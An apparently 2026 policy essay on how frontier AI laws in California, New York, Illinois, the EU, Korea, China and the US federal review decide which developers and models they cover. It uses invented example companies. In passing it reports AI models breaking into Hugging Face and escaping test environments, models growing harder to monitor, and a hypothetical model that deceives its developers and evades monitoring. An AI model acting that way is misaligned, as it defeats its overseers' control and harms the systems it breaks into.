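The argument for a model-based trigger is that every copy of a model has the same dangerous abilities, whoever uses it. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can do so for any customer, or for a thief who steals a copy. One developer can test for that ability far more easily than the thousands of businesses that use the model, most of which would not know how. A model-based trigger can also apply to developers of any size.

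Supporters of use-based regulation reply that a general-purpose model has no single level of risk. People use the same model to plan holidays, screen job applicants and check drug doses, and the agencies that oversee employers and hospitals already know what can go wrong in those settings. Lorica's default, in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), is to govern AI applications with each sector's existing laws. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also insists that existing laws apply to AI. Bonta has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the models that broke into Hugging Face.

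But those models were being tested inside OpenAI. No bank or hospital was using them, so a sector regulator would have had nothing to inspect beforehand, and a lawsuit comes only after the damage. Lorica himself would supplement sector law by giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal models and safety procedures, and by requiring reports of serious incidents involving those models.

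Use-based laws can also reach too far. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in decisions that could materially affect people's access to jobs or to services such as insurance. It defined those decisions so broadly that a business advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because it chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such paperwork would slow the spread of AI, since much of the benefit of a new technology comes from many businesses experimenting with it.

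The Texas bill is good evidence against broad new rules on use, but weaker evidence against Lorica's position, because he would mostly rely on laws that businesses already follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another objection that applies to both approaches. If training has made a model deceptive, its users usually cannot tell, and they may be the people it deceives.

### The argument for covering companies

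Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers as organisations. (Ball joined the White House's science office after writing the paper and, according to Singer and colleagues, now works at OpenAI.) They think the main purpose of regulating now is to gather evidence about what makes a model dangerous. A law that took effect only when a developer discovered a dangerous property would defeat that purpose by giving developers a reason not to look for one.

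The paper also argues that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one example, a company's most capable agent lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, but a much weaker model in the same company has it. Hundreds of small models working as a team could be as dangerous as one large model, even if each falls below a compute threshold.

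A law that requires a report on every new model also has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine their models. If models start learning continuously while people use them, legislators will have to decide whether that computation counts as training. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, they will have to decide whether to cover a small model built on it. A company-based law can avoid these questions by requiring developers to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found. It can also require them to report any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether or not they call the result a new model.

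Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI companies change more slowly than models. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, because developing a drug takes years and a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as a whole, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think AI is more like banking, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate models that millions of people already use.

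The Hugging Face break-in fits this account well. The models' hacking skill mattered, but so did a leaky test environment and the staff's decision to continue after an alert. This supports company-wide duties more than a company-based trigger, because a law triggered by a model can impose the same duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. Their case for a company-based trigger depends on whether leading companies are easier to identify than leading models, and Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that they are. Outsiders had overestimated the compute behind the company's models, but nobody doubted that Anthropic was a leading developer.

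Their sample trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. Including planned spending would bring a company under the law before it trained its first large model, which a capability test can't do. But the sample wording counts only spending on research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person. A company that spends $1.1 billion on AI could argue that it falls below the threshold because a tenth of that money had another aim.

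A company might also split into several smaller ones, each spending less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law has long dealt with this trick. For example, labour law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer, and bank regulators look at who controls whom. A suspicious split would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with small but dangerous developers. If dangerous abilities spread, a company far below the $1 billion threshold could build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose new or greater risks. They admit that they have no very good answer for the other developers. Another company-based law might work while there were only a few dangerous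 developers. After that, governments could restrict who may own or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Governments could also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which Ball and Ramakrishnan support. If they are right, a company-based law is necessary but won't be enough once dangerous models are cheap to build.

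### Revenue, spending or training cost?

Revenue is the easiest company test to check, because businesses already have to account for it. A California Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million a year to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis, so the figure reflects bargaining more than any estimate of risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that goes from nothing to $2 billion in a year doesn't count as large until the next. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the test also includes affiliates' revenue, which prevents a large company from avoiding it by putting its AI work in a subsidiary.

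ARI's blueprint for a federal law uses training cost instead. It would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

Two California bills introduced on December 7, 2026 count research spending more broadly. Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1) would revise SB 53 and apply its strongest requirements to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25.

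Senate Bill 27 (SB 27) would limit the share of computing power that the biggest developers devote to frontier research. It would apply to a developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe this test and some ways developers could avoid it. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

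Three invented companies show how much the choice of test matters:

- A laboratory has wealthy investors and no revenue. It spent $1.2 billion in the past year on frontier research, including $400 million on training, and its best model took 2 × 10^26 operations.
- A retailer has $50 billion in revenue and a small AI unit. The unit spent $60 million, including one training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations.
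- A start-up has no revenue and spent $30 million. It trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations that turns out to be dangerously good at biology.

| Test | Laboratory | Retailer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, heavier duties: 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Yes for compute, no for revenue: not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| ARI: 10^26 operations and at least $100 million on training | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
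| AB 1, strongest duties: 10^25 operations and over $100 million on frontier research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 27: 10^25 operations and over $1 billion on frontier research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: over $1 billion on AI research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 puts heavier duties on the retailer than on the laboratory, and it should do the reverse. The laboratory would have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. Because it has nothing to sell, it may never release a model, so outsiders would have few other ways to learn what it was doing. The retailer can easily afford the heavier duties, and its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but it does far less frontier research than the laboratory.

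Suppose the laboratory finds better methods and trains its best model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, but still spends $400 million on training. ARI's test would no longer cover the laboratory, because a developer has to meet both conditions. The two California bills would still cover it. Anthropic's disclosure makes this case look plausible.

Spending is harder to measure than revenue. A company that rents chips has invoices, but one that owns them has to spread their cost over several years. A cloud provider that invests in an AI developer might also give it a discount. A law would have to specify how to value computing power in each case.

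A developer can also change what it spends money on. Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 counts only research on models above 10^25 operations. If the laboratory moved $300 million of its research to smaller models, its total would fall to $900 million and the bill would no longer cover it. They also worry that start-ups could do research with a large developer's models, outside the bill's limits, and that the developer would then get the results. The legal tools that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite would be little help if the start-up were truly independent.

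Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need fewer updates than a model-based one. That is plausible if the aim is to follow the leading companies. But if the aim is to find everyone who can build a dangerous model, a fixed spending test goes out of date faster than a fixed compute threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve sixfold a year. If the computing power a dollar buys also doubles every two years, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 8.5-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today could then be matched for about $1.4 million in two years.

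### Should a few developers get special treatment?

All these tests concentrate attention on a handful of companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to think much more is needed. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't depend on making models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They want a broad range of defences, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. They also expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations adapt than by progress in capabilities, which makes it important to reform institutions, for instance by finding ways to test new drugs faster.

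This is more a warning about priorities than an argument against thresholds, and Bommasani helped lead the California report that SB 53 built on. A government that hires 50 experts to examine five AI companies may have none left to help hospitals and water utilities prepare for attacks.

But defenders also need to know what to prepare for. Anthropic chose to give software makers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and oversight would make such warnings depend less on a company's goodwill. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that defenders will probably need frontier models themselves, so how the leading companies develop them would still matter.

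Kapoor and colleagues have also tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, a central concern for people who want to monitor what companies do internally. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. That makes it less likely that those agents could have run a research programme alone. But agents can greatly speed up research without running it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

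Others worry that regulation will protect the companies it covers. In 2023, Toner and Fist named capture by powerful incumbents as a risk, but gave no figures for the cost of compliance. Much of that cost may be the same for companies of any size. A fixed cost of $5 million a year, for example, would take 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget and 10% of a $50 million one.

A high spending threshold avoids this by exempting small companies. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier companies, so the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

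That is a good reply to the concern about cost, but it doesn't address the concern about influence. ARI notes that the same three companies have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. They may want regulation because they know the risks best, but they could also steer it towards standards that suit the way they already work. A challenger would then have to adopt its rivals' methods as soon as it crossed the threshold. Under AB 1, a challenger that spends $95 million a year on frontier research would also have a reason to delay its next project or sell itself to a company that is already covered. Phasing in the duties over a year or two would give challengers more time to comply, but the three companies could still shape the standards.

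### Which disagreements are about facts?

The dispute over incumbents is partly about facts that nobody has collected. California could ask developers what they spent complying with SB 53 in the law's first year and compare that with their research budgets. If the state adopts a spending test, it could also check whether an unusual number of companies report totals just below the limit.

Incident records could show whether serious harm begins more often in training and testing, in a company's internal use of its models, or in customers' applications. A high share from customers' applications would support Lorica's preference for sector law, while a high share from the other two would support Ball and Ramakrishnan. For now the records are a poor guide, because much of what the public knows about internal incidents comes from voluntary disclosures by companies.

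The best trigger may also depend on the harm. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that different AI policies need different criteria for whom they cover, because algorithmic discrimination, for example, involves different systems and companies from other risks. A state could leave hiring and lending to existing law, use spending to choose which companies to examine, and run a cheap test on smaller developers' models for a few dangerous abilities.

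How much a state needs that last test depends on how quickly dangerous abilities spread. Researchers could measure the time between a leading company's model first passing a test of, say, its ability to help with biological weapons and a model from a company below the spending threshold passing it. If the gap is three years, officials who watch only the biggest spenders will have time to warn everyone else, but if it is six months, they will have little time to prepare before companies outside the law have the same ability.

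## Which developers and models do present laws cover?

Most laws on frontier AI first use training compute to determine which models they cover. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations. New York and Illinois have followed California in setting the threshold at 10^26 and applying most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The US government's reviews of unreleased models use a classified benchmark instead.

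The EU's duties apply to each model. In the three states, some duties apply to the company and others to the model, so a company can remain covered even if most of the rules don't apply to its newest model.

### The European rule

The AI Act has a lower tier for all general-purpose models and an upper tier for those with systemic risk. The lower tier covers models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission statement reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's definition, reproduced in SpringLex's online copy of the law, *Article 51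 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, leaves out models that are used only for research, development or prototyping and are not yet on the market.

The upper tier consists mainly of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, plus any that the Commission designates because it judges their capabilities or impact to be equivalent (DATUREX, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

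When a developer notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the upper tier. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. Developers in the upper tier must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A company's revenue affects the size of a possible fine but not which tier its model falls into.

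The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Its scientific panel of 60 independent experts had recently met for the first time. On August 24 the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

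Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a journalist asked the Commission on September 11 about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. A spokesman replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Outsiders need this information to work out which models the Act covers, because most of its duties apply only to models on the European market.

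In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures. If a developer understates its compute, its model can stay in the lower tier until somebody notices.

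### How California set its threshold

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) of 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, reports that SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to change which models the law covered.

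Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is a reason to cover more models. He also complained that the bill applied stringent standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, which is a reason to regulate uses.

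Newsom then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. It advised against relying on a single threshold, particularly a generic test of company size. A small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model, while a revenue test may cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

SB 53 ended up with a revenue test anyway, though it combined the test with a compute threshold. When legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million in September 2025, they also made other changes to meet opponents' concerns:

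- They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology would instead make recommendations to the legislature each year.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They excluded foundation models, meaning broadly trained general-purpose models, that fell below the compute threshold.

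The last change got less attention than the others, but it may have weakened the law most. An earlier version apparently covered large developers' models even if they were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 showed that those models are important.

The industry groups California Chamber of Commerce, Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still wanted amendments. According to the California Legislature's analysis for the final debate, *SB 53* (2025), they quoted the expert report's warning and argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They were right that the revenue test would miss small developers. But they also asked for lower penalties, 60 days to correct violations and fewer disclosures, which would have weakened the law for the companies it did cover.

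Anthropic supported SB 53. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definitions as SB 53, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a common model for state regulation. In all three states, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

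The original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. The amendments also dropped the act's clause on distillation,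 which had addressed a real weakness of compute thresholds.

The three laws still differ in some duties and exceptions. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
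|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement naming major owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers dangers from any foundation model | None in this law | Covers dangers from frontier models |
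| Exception for universities | None | Academic research at accredited New York colleges | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It will test a requirement that California dropped, and will start two years before California's audits would have begun.

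From January 2027, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. Officials will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and charge them the cost of administering the law. The list is a little like the register that Toner and Fist proposed in 2023. But the statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and doesn't have to list the models the company is training or planning.

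### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also imposes safety duties based on training compute. It leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. For these duties to apply, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A company that exceeds the compute threshold can still argue that its system doesn't meet the other conditions, much as it can in the EU.

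China's rules for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company offering such a service must register its algorithm and undergo a security assessment if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules set no compute or revenue threshold, so they can apply to a small chatbot that none of the American laws would cover. But they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they may not cover a powerful model used only internally.

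### Four developers under two laws

Four invented developers illustrate the differences between the European and Californian laws. All are based in California, and the three that are companies also offer their newest models in the EU.

- A large company has $5 billion in revenue. It once trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but trained its newest one from scratch with 6 × 10^25.
- A laboratory has no revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
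- A mid-sized company has $200 million in revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations.
- A private university has $3 billion in revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, which it uses only for research.

| Developer | EU: newest model | California: developer | California: newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Not a frontier model |
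| Laboratory | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Frontier model |
| Mid-sized company | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered | Not a frontier model |
| University | Outside the Act during research | Not covered | Not a frontier model |

The large company is the most important case because it resembles Anthropic as Kaplan described it. SB 53 treats anyone who has ever trained a frontier model as a frontier developer, so the company must publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The duties to summarize risks from internal use and to report critical incidents are also limited to frontier models. The company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

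As a result, the company could release its newest model without publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk, even if that model were more capable than the older one. If the new model deceived its developers and evaded their monitoring, SB 53 would encourage the company to report this but wouldn't require it to. If the company had promised in its framework to cover smaller models too, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise. But the company could withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework and a justification.

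The whistleblower rules are an exception. They apply to the company because it is a frontier developer, and they cover dangers from any of its foundation models. If a member of its safety staff took a serious concern about the new model to the attorney general, SB 53 would forbid the company to retaliate. For a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, an employee's tip might be the only information that SB 53 helps the state get.

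Illinois's law may not cover the large company at all. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while California's and New York's laws also include someone who "has trained" one. A company that had stopped training models above 10^26 operations could therefore argue that it no longer qualifies in Illinois, though a court might well reject that reading.

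The laboratory's model, by contrast, is clearly covered, but the laboratory has few obligations to the state. Before release, it must publish a transparency report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of this shows whether the model is dangerous. The laboratory must also report critical incidents, but all three states reserve their main penalties for large frontier developers. SB 53 itself provides no fine if the laboratory fails to report an incident.

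The mid-sized company has no duties under SB 53, but in the EU it has broadly the same duties as the other two companies. It could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the best. That would be a sensible outcome if the model is weak. If the model is unusually good for its compute, the Commission would at least have heard about it, while California would not.

The university's model is far too small for SB 53 and would enter the lower European tier only if the university put it on the market. California's revenue test counts an organisation's gross revenue from every source, so a private university that trained a model above 10^26 operations would apparently become a large frontier developer because of its tuition fees and other income. New York's law avoids this odd result for academic research. Few universities could afford to train such a model today, but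 the computing will get cheaper.

If leading models stay under 10^26 operations, state laws will cover well-known companies but few of their current models. New York and Illinois copied this threshold, so their laws would have the same gap. With a common standard, companies don't have to work out three different sets of rules, but no state covers what the others miss.

The EU's lower threshold would probably cover many of these models, and the Commission can still designate any that fall below 10^25. California could partly fix the problem by requiring large frontier developers to assess and report on all their most capable models, whatever the compute. That would cover the large company in the table, but not a new developer that had never crossed 10^26.

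### Who can move the threshold?

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, a form of regulation that it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can then object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to brief governments in September on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed itself, although experts and governments had urged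 a change and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in August 2026, when Maldonado wrote about it.

The delay may have helped. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, the EU would not presume that most of the Claude models released in 2026 pose systemic risk, and would have to designate them one by one to cover them.

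California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's scope, and the legislature can ignore them. SB 1047 would have let a board change the scope by regulation, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general do so. By January 1 each year, starting in 2027, the department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. According to the committee's analysis, it may propose tests based on capabilities as well as new numbers. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed a law with a 10^25 threshold, like the draft that David Sacks attacked in October, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same threshold.

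The legislative route is slow compared with the technology. The department's first report is due about 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen about ninefold by then. A California bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, when the compute needed would have fallen about 56-fold. An ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the law would by then take about 1.8 × 10^24, well below even the 10^25 that AB 1 proposes.

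New York and Illinois will take longer still to review their laws. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services must recommend any updates by January 2028, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency by January 2029. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, which might let it ask large frontier developers about their smaller models. But the 10^26 threshold is in the statute, so the office probably can't change it.

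An agency that can lower a threshold to cover a dangerous model can also raise it when companies or governments complain, and France and Germany pressed for a higher one. A change could also bring companies under the law before they have time to prepare. A legislature could limit both risks by setting a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and letting the agency move the threshold within it after several months' notice.

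## Can oversight work when the test for coverage is secret?

A company can usually tell from the text of SB 53 or the AI Act whether the law covers it. It can't do this for the US federal review of unreleased models, because the government hasn't published the test for which models are covered or the framework for taking part. Even so, officials have delayed or interrupted access to several leading models since June 2026.

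### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 required officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, takes it to include deciding whether each model is covered.

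The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. When a draft circulated in May, Lawfare explained that the purpose was to let the government and the partners find and patch software flaws before everyone else had the model.

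Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a review before release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

The May draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tillipman recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One objection was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Trump signed the shorter version 12 days later. Under its Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

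### What happened next

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The action cut off Americans as well as foreigners, although the Brennan Center (2026) described it as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Access returned on July 1.

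On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Adam Conner published by the Center for American Progress.

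The framework was due on August 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, it was complete by then and officials were discussing next steps with industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the finished framework with technology companies. The officials didn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A month later, Axios reported that even the companies briefed on it were essentially relying on memory.

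According to leaked information reported by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the government wants to review models as close to launch as possible and would keep them in high-security environments that log access in detail. Even the developer's staff would have limited access during the review. That might reduce internal use for a month, but only once the model is nearly ready to launch.

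Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August and sued for it on September 1 (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides.

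The refusal, dated October 30, came with an index of the withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the records.

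The earliest of those messages is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework. Apparently, officials were clearing early users of covered models before they had finished writing down how the process would work.

### Which text defines a covered model?

Accounts of the review differ on which models it covers. The Center for American Progress describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. People who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) said the framework limits the category to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who also said the framework exempts open-weight models.

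The order itself supports neither definition. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model." The order requires officials to measure cyber capability and specifies who sets the threshold. It doesn't require a covered model to be general-purpose or state-of-the-art, and it doesn't exempt open weights. Under the order alone, coverage could extend to a small model that is good only at breaking into computers, or to a model anyone can download.

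The exemption for open-weight models therefore comes from the framework. If the leaks are accurate, the NSA could decide that an open-weight model exceeds the threshold, and the government would still have no procedure for reviewing it. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that such models can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones, and cites Moonshot's Kimi K3, which escaped its test environment.

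Publishing the framework would settle what it covers. In October, Conner still listed its coverage among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), along with who has the document and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which can test unreleased models only if American companies are free to provide them.

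### How a voluntary review can bind

The administration formally denies in Section 3(c) that it licenses models, and officials continue to call the framework voluntary. They are right in a narrow legal sense, since the order doesn't make it illegal to release a model that the NSA has never seen. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system because the order cites no statute that would allow one.

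But Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, which were all the Commerce Department needed to act against Anthropic. A company that declines the review breaks no rule, but it can't be sure its model will stay on the market.

*License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks after Anthropic lost two models. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in practice. So does Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks it could be more burdensome than anything under President Joe Biden, according to Semafor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced its limited release.

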